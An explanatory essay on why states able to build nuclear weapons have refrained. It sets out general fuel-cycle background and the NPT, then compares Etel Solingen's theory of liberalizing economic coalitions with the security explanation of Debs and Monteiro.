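# Liberalizing Coalitions and Economic Integration as an Explanation of Nuclear Restraint

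## Why states that could build nuclear weapons did not

Nuclear restraint is the decision by a state that could build nuclear weapons not to seek them, or to stop before it has them. Most states with that ability have chosen restraint. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Several dozen other states have had the industry and the scientists to build nuclear weapons. The political scientist Etel Solingen explains their restraint by domestic politics, and above all by how a government's supporters earn their living. Rival explanations emphasize military threats and alliances, or economic pressure from the United States.

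### The forecasts and the count

Officials and scholars of the 1950s and 1960s expected many more nuclear states. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects their forecasts. In 1957 American intelligence analysts thought that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce weapons within ten years from their own resources. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research body, scored countries on technical and industrial capability and concluded that twelve could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy in February 1963 that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. A 1963 intelligence estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, also examined eight candidates,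 but with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa.

Kennedy gave the warning publicly a month after McNamara's memorandum. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as predicting perhaps "ten nuclear powers instead of four" by 1970, and a possible 15, 20 or 25 at some point in the 1970s. These figures were totals, although later writers, including Yusuf, often report that he predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Even the totals were far too high. The British writer Leonard Beaton was also far off when he thought in 1966 that the number of potential nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995.

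McNamara's forecast was better than most. Four of his eight countries (China, Israel, India and South Africa) did build weapons, though India first tested a device only in 1974 and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. He also rated how much each government wanted the bomb in his memorandum, with China high, Israel moderate to high, and most of the others low or unclear. Many forecasters did not do this, and Yusuf argues that they treated technology as the driving factor and paid too little attention to intent. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Canada was already a counterexample, since Beaton and his co-author John Maddox dated its ability to build a bomb to 1957.

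In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2006) calculated that only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons had done so, and that the rate of new nuclear states had hardly changed since the 1950s.

It is harder to establish how many states explored or pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons (today's nine nuclear-armed states plus South Africa). Seven states therefore launched a programme without acquiring a weapon, and 14 only explored one. However, a second notice of the paper, on the website of a research centre that co-published it, gives 16 programmes instead of 17.

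The counts differ because scholars draw the line between exploring and pursuing in different places, and because governments hide what they are doing. President Tito of Yugoslavia ordered a weapons project in 1974, but it achieved nothing, so some datasets list Yugoslavia as a pursuer and others as an explorer. Many lists count the Argentine military government of the 1970s as a seeker, but Hymans argues that it was not, because the junta regarded the bomb as a "strategic absurdity". These choices affect any test of a theory, because if Argentina never wanted the bomb, it had no weapons programme for economic reform or anything else to stop.

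### From reactor to weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a very fast chain reaction. Two kinds are in common use, and a civilian nuclear industry can bring a state close to having either.

Highly enriched uranium is one of the materials used to make nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. An enrichment plant, usually thousands of centrifuges linked together, raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, but weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, and a state that has reached reactor grade has already done well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

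The other is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. A state that buys its reactor fuel abroad and does not reprocess it therefore gets electricity without bomb material. For its inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the approximate amount at which a first bomb becomes possible.

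*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines why governments chose uranium or plutonium for their weapons, considering factors including a state's uranium resources and how visible the work would be. According to Yusuf, American analysts expected China's first device to use plutonium, but the device tested in 1964 used highly enriched uranium.

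Once a state has the material, it still has to design a weapon. The simplest design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The United States used this design in the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. Plutonium needs a harder method, implosion, in which precisely timed explosives squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. A test shows whether the design works, and more engineering makes the device small and sturdy enough for an aircraft or a missile.

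A government can stop at any of these points. It can buy reactors without building enrichment or reprocessing plants. It can build one of those plants but do no weapons work, or design a bomb but not make one. It can even test and then pause, as India did after 1974. Hymans compares the process to a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs, which states climb down as well as up, and he objects to grouping states that could build the bomb with those that have it. Mattiacci and Jones, who model the whole process statistically and allow for reversals, find that states with more of the technical capacity are more likely both to seek and to acquire weapons. But a power reactor does not by itself give a state that capacity, and Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power programmes have seldom led to an attempt to build the bomb.

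*Atomic Bombast* (Stimson Center, 1996) calls countries "virtual" nuclear weapon states if they have the know-how, technology and access to fissile material to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. Sweden is one. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Physics Today) describes more than twenty years of Swedish work on a programme capable of producing an arsenal, before the government signed away the option in 1968.

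### The treaty, safeguards, guarantees and hedging

Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

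*The Nuclear Club*, a history of how governments made nonproliferation rules, traces them to the regional crises of the 1960s and a growing world market in reactors. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, thought other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. But it also thought a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread.

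The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting, to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then check the state's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. Safeguards do not forbid a state to own an enrichment plant, and for decades inspectors looked mainly at declared sites. An Additional Protocol, agreed in 1997, gave them wider access in the states that accept it. In Hymans's view, the system began to gain some credibility only then, so fear of inspectors can hardly explain the restraint of the 1960s and 1970s.

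The treaty is now under strain. NPT members meet periodically to review it, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 meeting broke down over a single regional issue, Iran, much as the 2015 and 2022 meetings had broken down over others. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*). The same month, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua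 (Diao and Shadati, 2026).

Some states can rely on a security guarantee instead of building their own bomb. This is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has given such promises to its NATO allies and to Japan and South Korea. Yusuf attributes the low interest of several European governments in nuclear weapons in 1960 to their trust in the American guarantee. During the Cold War, people often argued about whether to trust such a promise, because an American president might have had to risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Berlin.

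Hedging means keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without building them. Levite, then a visiting fellow at Stanford University, placed it between pursuing weapons and abandoning a programme, and argued that it helps to explain why the worst forecasts of the 1960s never came true. Hedging also makes restraint harder to identify, because a hedging state looks from outside much like one that has lost interest, and its government may not have decided between the two.

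### Protected industry and export industry

The economic explanations of restraint rest on a contrast between two ways in which poorer countries tried to industrialise after the Second World War.

Import substitution is the replacement of imports with protected domestic production. A government that wants its country to make its own cars, for example, can heavily tax or ban foreign ones, so that local buyers have to take the local model even if it is worse and costs more. India and much of Latin America and the Middle East followed this policy for decades. The factories need few foreign customers, but they depend on continued protection, as do their workers, the managers of state-owned plants and the officials who hand out import licences. They still have ties to the world economy because they have to pay for foreign machinery and often for foreign oil.

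Under export-led growth, the government pushes firms to sell abroad, for instance through cheap credit, a favourable exchange rate and easy access to imported parts. The standard examples are Taiwan and South Korea from the 1960s on. Firms lose orders if they cannot match their foreign rivals, and the whole country can lose much more if it frightens customers, lenders or investors. In practice, governments mix export promotion with protection of the home market. South Korea exported cars for years while keeping most foreign cars out. Partly for this reason, the usual statistical measure, trade openness (exports plus imports as a share of national output), captures the difference between the two policies only roughly.

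The economic penalty for seeking nuclear weapons is the trade, finance, technology, aid and investment that a state expects to lose by doing so. Other things being equal, this penalty matters more to a country that depends on exports.

### Decisions after 1970

Much of the debate concerns decisions made after about 1970, because the penalty for seeking nuclear weapons grew around then. France and China broke no general treaty when they tested in the 1960s. Once the NPT was in force, a member that sought weapons was violating the treaty, and other governments had legal grounds to punish it. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the US Congress wrote penalties into American law. Meanwhile, more governments came to depend on foreign loans, factories and customers.

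The states considered likely to build nuclear weapons also changed. Yusuf reports that in 1975 the CIA named ten countries with both the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons. Most of the ten were developing countries still choosing between protection and exports, so they suit an economic theory better than Canada or Belgium does.

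However, Hymans's figures show that well before 1970 far more states could build nuclear weapons than had them, and Canada and Italy held back without a treaty requiring it. The changes of the 1970s cannot have caused that earlier restraint. They did create a penalty for pursuing the bomb that rose with a country's dependence on world markets, and scholars can look for the effect of that penalty.

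Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* was a prominent challenge to the older assumption that states seek the bomb mainly for military reasons. Scholars now offer three competing explanations for the cases since 1970. The coalition explanation, which Solingen restates in *Author's Response*, is that leaders who gain and keep power by delivering growth through the world economy avoid the bomb because pursuing it would damage that growth, while leaders who reject the world economy have less to lose. In the security explanation, as Monteiro and Debs (2014) present it in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, the decision depends on how grave a threat a state faces, how strong it is against its adversaries and how much protection its allies give it. The outside-pressure explanation is that states that depend on the United States give up their programmes when Washington threatens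 to withdraw its support. Other scholars stress norms, since most governments want to be seen as good international citizens, or the psychology of leaders. Hymans favours the psychological explanation and traces the decision to build to a leader's mixture of fear and national pride.

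## The coalition explanation: governments that live by exports avoid the bomb

South Korea, Taiwan and Israel each faced much the same military dangers for thirty years, yet some of them changed their nuclear policies. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) argued that a constant threat cannot by itself explain a changing policy. She looked instead to changes in the ruling coalition, meaning the economic interests, parties, officials and officers whose support keeps a government in power. She proposed that coalitions opening their economies to the world would be more willing to give up the nuclear option than coalitions that relied on protectionism.

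In 1994 Solingen asked which governments would enter a binding regional arrangement, ideally a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in which all the states of a region agree to ban the weapons from their territory. She called the undecided governments "fence-sitters". In her 2007 book, *Nuclear Logics*, she took on the broader question of why some states seek nuclear weapons and others renounce them. She compared four cases in East Asia (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea) with five in the Middle East (Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya). Renunciation has been normal in East Asia since the late 1960s, with North Korea as the exception, while in the Middle East Egypt's restraint is unusual.

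A state can show nuclear restraint without joining the NPT. Argentina and Brazil refused to join for decades, but by her account they still refrained from building weapons.

The theory covers only governments that had to decide whether to build nuclear weapons after the first five nuclear states had chosen to do so. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, accepts that military competition explains those five decisions almost by itself.

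### Who belongs to each coalition

Opening an economy means lowering trade barriers, letting in foreign investment, selling state-owned firms and loosening government control of markets. Each step helps some people and hurts others, and Solingen groups people by what they stand to gain or lose.

The liberalizing coalition includes exporters, along with banks and industrial groups large enough to survive without state protection. It also includes owners of liquid assets, who have strong influence because they can move their money abroad if the government frightens them. Smaller firms join if they export or supply exporters, as do the skilled workers of all these firms. The central bank and the finance ministry tend to side with them, since a quarrel with foreign lenders makes their work much harder. Solingen also includes managers, scientists, teachers and other professionals who work with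 information, because they tend to favour an open world economy and a free exchange of knowledge.

The inward-looking side draws on firms that compete with imports and sell mainly at home, often with help from the state. Unskilled workers, state employees, many small businesses and graduates who cannot find suitable work have reason to fear foreign competition or budget cuts. Economic reform would deprive politicians of the state-enterprise jobs they hand out to reward followers. It also usually brings spending cuts, so armed forces that import their weapons often join as well. In the Middle East and South Asia, militant religious movements have gained followers from popular anger at austerity that seems to come from abroad. These movements can end up allied with protected manufacturers, with whom they may have little else in common.

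However, the armed forces do not all have the same interests. In her 1995 article, Solingen pointed out that a government can win the army's consent to nuclear restraint by supplying it with conventional weapons. Generals may also accept inspections and equality with a rival more easily in nuclear matters than in tanks and aircraft. The nuclear agencies have more to lose, because effective safeguards would confine them to civilian work.

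She calls these coalitions "liberalizing" rather than "liberal" because they open the economy gradually and selectively, often under firm state direction. They need not be democratic. One of her clearest cases is South Korea under Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a coup. Most governments mix the two strategies. Sometimes neither side can hold power long enough to carry out its policy, as in Argentina for much of the period after 1945.

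### How a weapons programme threatens a liberalizing government

Few of these groups care about nuclear weapons as such. In Solingen's example, a company that imports advanced computers has no reason to follow its country's nuclear policy until that policy makes the computers harder to buy. The penalties of the 1970s, which punished countries for vague nuclear policies as well as openly hostile ones, gave such companies that reason.

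Solingen also gives a reason unrelated to trade. Governments came to see that nuclear weapons do not always make a state safer and may make it less safe. As that doubt spread, it became harder to treat a nuclear programme as above ordinary politics, and other groups began to judge it by how it affected them.

A leader needs the support of some of these groups and cannot satisfy all of them. Solingen calls the strategy for winning and keeping that support a model of political survival. A leader who promises growth through exports needs foreign customers, lenders and investors to deliver it, and a weapons programme puts their help at risk. Foreign governments may close their markets or hold back credit, as Japan did in 1992 when it withheld loans from Pakistan over its nuclear activities. They may also refuse to sell technology, which was a risk for South Korea in the 1970s because it depended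 on imported oil and was counting on Western-built reactors to power its heavy industry. The country's reputation also suffers, and investors may avoid a state that seems to be heading for a confrontation, even without sanctions. If growth then slows, exporters, bankers and skilled workers have reason to abandon the government.

They will probably object earlier than that. Solingen stresses that businesses and ministries anticipate foreign penalties as well as reacting to them. A finance minister can block a weapons proposal in a private meeting by describing what lenders would do. The prospect of a penalty is then enough to stop the proposal, and historians may find little evidence of this outside the minutes of the meeting.

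Restraint also brings rewards that a government can use at home. Debt relief, aid, food imports and access to foreign markets help it compensate people hurt by reform and so widen its support. When Argentina, Brazil and South Africa made firm commitments to nuclear restraint around 1990, suppliers soon took them off the lists of countries barred from buying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

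Solingen thinks liberalizers give up the bomb for money and also because they want to shrink the state, which a nuclear weapons programme enlarges. In a set of lecture slides, Solingen calls nuclear programmes allies of inward-looking coalitions. These programmes create technical bureaucracies that dwarf other economic activities and escape formal control of their budgets. The 1994 article cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have needed three-quarters of the spending in India's proposed fourth five-year plan. A reformer who closes such a programme saves money and weakens the officials and contractors most likely to resist other reforms. Argentina's navy had controlled the country's nuclear programme for more than 35 years when planners under President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, set out to privatise it.

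The theory predicts that liberalizers will try to cut the programme even when no foreign government is pressing them, because they also dislike what it does at home. If they were held back only by fear of penalties, they would lose interest in restraint whenever penalties looked unlikely. Solingen's cases seldom allow a clean test of this prediction. She describes American and Soviet pressure against the spread of nuclear weapons as constant throughout the Cold War, so her liberalizers were nearly always under some foreign pressure while they pursued their domestic aims.

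### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, exports equal 40 per cent of output in Country A and 5 per cent in Country B. Each country starts a weapons programme and loses a quarter of its exports as a result. Country A loses 10 per cent of its output, which is a depression, while Country B loses 1.25 per cent, which is no worse than a mild recession.

The sum is crude because it leaves out loans and investment, whose loss would add to the damage. It also ignores that the country might sell the goods elsewhere, and that many exports contain imported parts, so a lost sale costs the exporting country less than the full price.

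Solingen says explicitly that the gains that count are those of particular coalitions, and that trade need not benefit the country at large to have its effect. The ratio of exports to output therefore does not settle whether a government will avoid the bomb. Suppose that Country C, like Country A, exports 40 per cent of its output and would lose 10 per cent of output. In Country A the government's supporters earn 80 per cent of their income from exports, so losing a quarter of the exports would reduce their income by 20 per cent. In Country C the government's supporters earn only 10 per cent of their income from exports, so they would lose 2.5 per cent. Although the national loss would be the same, only Country A's government would badly hurt the people who keep it in office.

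Oil states can resemble Country C. Under Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi state accounted for more than 80 per cent of the country's output, and the regime's support came from state enterprises, protected industries and the people who lived off them. But Iraq also exported a great deal of oil, so anyone looking only at the trade figures could have mistaken it for an open economy.

A government can also change its strategy before its economic figures change. Egypt's President Sadat launched his opening to foreign capital, the *infitah*, in 1974, the same year that Egypt and Iran first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East. Egypt's foreign debt rose from 1.64 billion dollars in 1970 to 10 billion in 1978, partly because of the opening. If Solingen is right about the connection, Sadat was protecting the investment and aid he hoped to attract more than any he already had. This makes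 the theory harder to test, because a leader's hopes are harder to measure than trade openness.

### What inward-looking leaders gain from the bomb

Like Country B or Country C, an inward-looking government can start a weapons programme without doing much harm to its supporters. Solingen argues that such a government also has more to gain, because the bomb is useful in nationalist politics at home.

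The programme gives jobs, contracts and budgets to state laboratories, state firms and parts of the military, which tend to support such governments anyway. It also helps to hold the coalition together. Protected manufacturers, public employees and religious militants want different things, and their leaders unite them with stories about foreign domination and national self-reliance. Solingen calls this "mythmaking", a term she borrows from the political scientist Jack Snyder. A home-made bomb suits such a story because it shows that the nation can master very difficult technology without outside help. She argues that North Korea's nuclear programme became evidence that the regime was still viable once the South's economic success was plain.

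The achievement does not even have to be real. In the early 1950s Argentina's President Perón announced that the country had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by Ronald Richter, the Austrian physicist who ran the programme. The programme survived both the fraud and Perón's fall in 1955, and it kept its reputation as a symbol of self-reliance.

A government can get these benefits without a finished weapon. According to Solingen, the armed forces of India and Pakistan did not necessarily want an open deterrent in the early 1990s, but leaving the nuclear question unsettled protected their budgets better than renunciation would have. A coalition that benefits from this ambiguity may prefer hedging to building, which is one reason the theory supports firmer predictions about refusals to commit than about bombs.

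Radical movements in the Middle East won support by promising schools, clinics and jobs as well as defiance of the West. Solingen expected the cost of those promises to also limit what they could spend on arms. Much of the money for either would have to come from exports, especially oil, so even a government that publicly rejected the world economy would need to keep selling to it.

### The limits of the claim

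Solingen describes the connection as "a pattern, not an infallible rule". In 1994 she gave China as an exception, where leaders strongly favoured trade while resisting other international rules. She thought other governments were becoming less tolerant of that combination.

In the theory's later form, an inward-looking coalition is nearly necessary for a weapons programme begun after 1970, but not sufficient. Many protectionist and nationalist governments never tried to build a bomb. Cuba, for example, stayed outside the NPT until 2002 but, as far as anyone knows, had no weapons programme. The theory is therefore better at predicting which states will not build nuclear weapons than which of the others will.

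A government's nuclear choices also depend on its neighbours. In *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (East Asia Forum, 2017), which restates her argument, Solingen connects nuclear ambitions with inward-looking economic models both at home and in the surrounding region. Exporters want a calm region because investors dislike the risk of war, and a government whose neighbours share that interest can give up weapons more safely. Giving them up is much harder for a liberalizing government surrounded by hostile nationalist ones. Solingen wrote in 1994 that no Labour leader in Israel was in a position to give up the nuclear option unilaterally while most Arab states refused to recognise the country's existence.

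The 2017 restatement also pointed out that neither North Korea's weapons nor China's rise had led other East Asian states to build nuclear weapons. That is still true in 2026, but it supports the theory only weakly, because American protection could also explain Japanese and South Korean restraint.

Timing also matters, because giving up a finished weapon is harder than stopping a programme halfway. People generally mind losing something more than never getting it, and once an arsenal exists, officers, laboratories and a proud public have a stake in keeping it. A liberalizing government that inherits a bomb may therefore keep it, even though it would have stopped the programme had it come to power before the bomb was built. For a similar reason, Solingen set aside Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil at independence and had never had to decide whether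 to acquire them.

Some liberalizing coalitions are too weak to act on their preferences. Opponents accuse them of selling out to foreigners, and a government with a thin majority may keep the nuclear programme to avoid appearing to confirm the accusation. Foreign lenders can weaken these coalitions further by demanding cuts so harsh that voters turn to the nationalists. Liberalizing governments can also warn their creditors that nationalists will take over unless the terms improve, a tactic Solingen calls "reverse conditionality".

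Solingen does not claim that coalitions explain everything. In a reply to reviewers of *Nuclear Logics*, she argued that scholars who leave coalitions out will overestimate the other causes. For example, if an export strategy leads a government both to seek an American alliance and to avoid the bomb, a scholar who records only the alliance will attribute the whole effect to it. This is a fair point, but scholars who leave out the American role can also overestimate the effect of coalitions. If the United States made the export strategies of South Korea and Taiwan possible by protecting them and buying their goods, their nuclear restraint was partly due to Washington.

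### Why she prefers this account to one based on democracy

When Solingen wrote her 1994 article, the best-known theory about domestic politics and war was that democracies do not fight each other. People often assumed that the spread of democracy would also help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody had developed that argument systematically, so she tried to do so before arguing against it.

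Voters in a democracy would suffer in a nuclear war, so they should be reluctant to rely on nuclear threats against a fellow democracy for their safety. Democratic governments also debate their policies in public, so it is harder for them to cheat on an agreement, and their promises usually bind their successors. Two democratic neighbours should therefore find it fairly easy to renounce nuclear weapons together. A democracy facing a dictatorship cannot rely on any of this and might well want a bomb. The United States, Britain and France fit the argument, since each armed against a dictatorship.

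The would-be nuclear states fit the explanation based on democracy less well. India and Pakistan failed to agree on mutual disarmament at times when both had elected governments. The military rulers of Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980. Both democracies and dictatorships signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which set up Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 under Park, who did not have to satisfy voters. Elections can also strengthen support for the bomb. In India, polls showed majority support for nuclear weapons, and some politicians in the ruling Congress party wanted the bomb for that reason.

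Argentina and Brazil allow a closer comparison because both returned to civilian rule in the mid-1980s, several years before either adopted thorough economic reform. If democracy were the main cause, the nuclear breakthrough should have come soon after the change of regime. The first civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, continued the cooperation, but only at a moderate pace. The two countries explicitly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990, under Menem and Brazil's Fernando Collor, who were both opening their economies quickly. The timing favours Solingen's explanation, but democracy may still have had a slower effect, since civilian governments may have needed those years to get control of programmes that the armed forces had sheltered.

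She leaves some room for that possibility. She suggests that economic reform probably needs democracy to last, in which case many of the governments that negotiate such agreements will be democratic. But she thinks opening the economy may lead to both democracy and nuclear cooperation.

### What would count against the theory

Solingen says her framework produces four scenarios for the future, two that would support her argument and two that would not. The argument would fail most plainly if a securely established liberalizing coalition started a weapons programme and persisted with it. It would also fail if an inward-looking coalition effectively gave up its nuclear option without being forced to and without changing its economic strategy. A single clear exception would have disproved her 1994 claim that, among the states that had considered the nuclear option over the previous three decades,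 only liberalizing coalitions had made effective commitments to give it up.

Some of the ways Solingen says new nuclear states could emerge are consistent with her theory. A world recession could discredit the exporters and bring nationalists to power, and the theory predicts that nationalists are more likely to build a bomb. She also allows that liberalizing leaders might stumble into a nuclear programme by playing to nationalist feeling and misjudging the consequences. Leaders do make such mistakes, but if every liberalizer who builds a bomb is said to have made one, no case could count against the theory. And since Solingen offers only probabilities, which she regards as the best that social science can do, it is unclear how many exceptions would undermine the theory.

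The coalition explanation also risks circular reasoning. A scholar who already knows which governments wanted the bomb may describe those governments as inward-looking and the rest as liberalizing. Solingen makes the same complaint about the security explanation, whose supporters can always decide after a nuclear test that the state must have felt acutely insecure.

Solingen mostly identifies coalitions by evidence unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as tariffs, privatisation, relations with the International Monetary Fund and the sources of a party's support. But she makes exceptions. In describing the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party then in opposition in India, she lists its rejection of the NPT alongside its hostility to the World Bank and to trade agreements. Israel's Likud had begun as the party of free enterprise, but she places it nearer the inward-looking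 side, partly because of its newer supporters, such as small businesses and settlers, and partly because it distrusted international institutions and resisted giving up territory. Those last two are attitudes to security, so it is not surprising that they go together with an attitude to nuclear weapons.

She says India, Israel and Iran kept their nuclear options open because their liberalizers were weak. In Argentina, she can show this weakness without pointing to the nuclear programme, since reformers repeatedly lost control of economic policy before 1990. The explanation is circular where the only sign of weakness is that the nuclear programme survived.

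Solingen published her classifications in 1994, so some of them can be checked against later events. She had placed Menem's government firmly on the liberalizing side and reported its readiness to join the NPT, and Argentina joined in 1995. Brazil followed in 1998 under another reforming president. In India, she had noted that the BJP wanted both to ban foreign loans, investment and imports and to build and deploy nuclear weapons. The party took office in March 1998 and tested nuclear weapons in May. She was right about its nuclear policy, but the BJP continued opening the economy, so it was less inward-looking in power than it had been in opposition.

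The theory did worse in Pakistan. Solingen had described Nawaz Sharif as a politician who favored free markets and foreign investment and had business support, and whose government had proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1991. Sharif was prime minister again in May 1998, when Pakistan answered India's nuclear tests with its own. Solingen also expected Israel's Labour government, elected in 1992, to become more willing to join a regional arrangement and eventually a nuclear-weapon-free zone. No such zone exists, but she had said any nuclear concession would depend on a comprehensive peace, which never came, and Labour lost power in 1996.

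This mixed record rules out the worst version of the charge against her. If she had simply labelled governments according to their nuclear choices, she could not have been wrong about Sharif. The record does not show how much her knowledge of earlier nuclear decisions influenced her descriptions of earlier governments. To find out, researchers would have to classify a country's governments from tariff, budget and lending records without knowing its nuclear history, and only then compare the results with its nuclear decisions.

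## The security explanation: threats, military power and alliances decide

Nawaz Sharif's nuclear tests of May 1998 fit Solingen's theory poorly, but military danger easily explains them. India, which had fought three wars with Pakistan, had tested its own weapons about two weeks earlier. According to the security explanation, Sharif's views on free markets mattered little, because almost any Pakistani leader would have done the same.

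### Self-help

The simplest version of this explanation comes from neorealism, which the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz founded. No world government protects states from each other, so each must look after itself and aims, at a minimum, to survive. A few nuclear weapons can protect a small country from a much larger one, since no conquest is worth the loss of several cities. Waltz concluded that outsiders could not stop a government that was determined to get nuclear weapons. In 1995, Bradley Thayer called security "the only necessary and sufficient cause" of their spread.

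Some of the history fits the security explanation. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons to counter the United States, India to counter China, and Pakistan to counter India. But if being threatened were enough, many more states would have them. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, point to West Germany, Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan, which all faced serious threats and never got the bomb.

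Other scholars had tried to repair the theory. Mitchell Reiss argued that governments lose interest in the bomb when the threat fades. T.V. Paul argued that they hold back when a bomb would make them less safe, because they would lose an ally or start an arms race. Debs and Monteiro think neither repair is enough. South Korea and Taiwan held back even though the threats to them did not fade, and the Soviet Union and Pakistan built weapons despite the likelihood of an arms race.

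### Wanting the bomb and being able to get it

Debs and Monteiro accept that states want nuclear weapons for their security, but they also consider how a new bomb would affect other countries. Adversaries would lose some of their power over the state that built it, while allies would lose influence over that state and might be dragged into its wars. Because both have reasons to interfere, a state needs what Debs and Monteiro call willingness and opportunity to build one.

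A state is willing to build the bomb if doing so would improve its security by more than the programme costs. This requires a serious threat. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building a bomb there would be stupid because "we have no threats". A state with strong conventional forces is less willing, since it can already defend itself.

A state's opportunity to build the bomb depends on whether an adversary would attack before the bomb was ready. A preventive attack makes sense only if the war would harm the adversary less than living with the new nuclear state. If it does make sense, the state building the bomb either gives up its programme for fear of an attack or risks one. It could avoid both only by finishing the bomb in secret, which, according to Debs and Monteiro, no state in this position has ever managed.

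A militarily strong state therefore has less to gain from nuclear weapons than a weak one, and is less likely to want them. If it does want them, it is more likely to get them, because attacking a strong state to stop it would bring heavier losses.

An ally also has two effects, which are easier to see with invented numbers. A threatened state without allies values the bomb at 10 and would give up 4 to build it, so it wants to go ahead. Its adversary would lose 8 if the state succeeded but only 5 in a preventive war, so the adversary would attack and the state cannot build the bomb.

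Now suppose the state has an ally that is only partly reliable. The ally might join the war, which raises the adversary's expected losses from 5 to 12, so attacking is no longer worthwhile. The ally's protection also reduces the bomb's value to the state from 10 to 6, but 6 is still more than the programme costs. The state builds a bomb that it could not have built alone. With a fully reliable ally, the bomb might be worth only 2 to the state, and the state would not build it.

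Debs and Monteiro sort their cases in roughly this way:

| Situation | Does the state want the bomb? | Can it get the bomb? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | No | Irrelevant | Brazil |
| Serious threat, strong, no protector | Yes | Yes, an attack would cost too much | Soviet Union |
| Serious threat, weak, no protector | Yes | No, an adversary would attack | Iraq |
| Serious threat, reliable protector | No | Irrelevant | Japan |
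| Serious threat, weak, doubtful protector | Yes | Yes, unless the protector forces it to stop | Pakistan built, Taiwan stopped |

The theory may also explain why statistical studies disagree about whether alliances prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. An average over all allies would combine those that felt safe enough to do without nuclear weapons and those that felt safe enough from attack to build them.

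The security explanation depends mainly on two historical claims. Debs and Monteiro say that no state has acquired nuclear weapons without believing it was in serious danger, and that no weak state has done so without a nuclear-armed protector. They also expected few new nuclear states as long as American military power remained dominant. None has appeared since they wrote in 2016, but that is also consistent with Solingen's theory.

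North Korea is the hardest case for the claim about weak states. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), by Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang, concludes that most theories gave this poor country, under constant threat of attack, little chance of building nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro reply that its conventional forces could do enough damage in South Korea to deter a strike, whatever its unreliable Chinese ally did. The reply is reasonable, but it changes what "weak" means. North Korea is far weaker than the United States and South Korea by any ordinary measure, so strength must here mean the damage a state could do if attacked, which is harder to measure in advance than the size of its army or economy.

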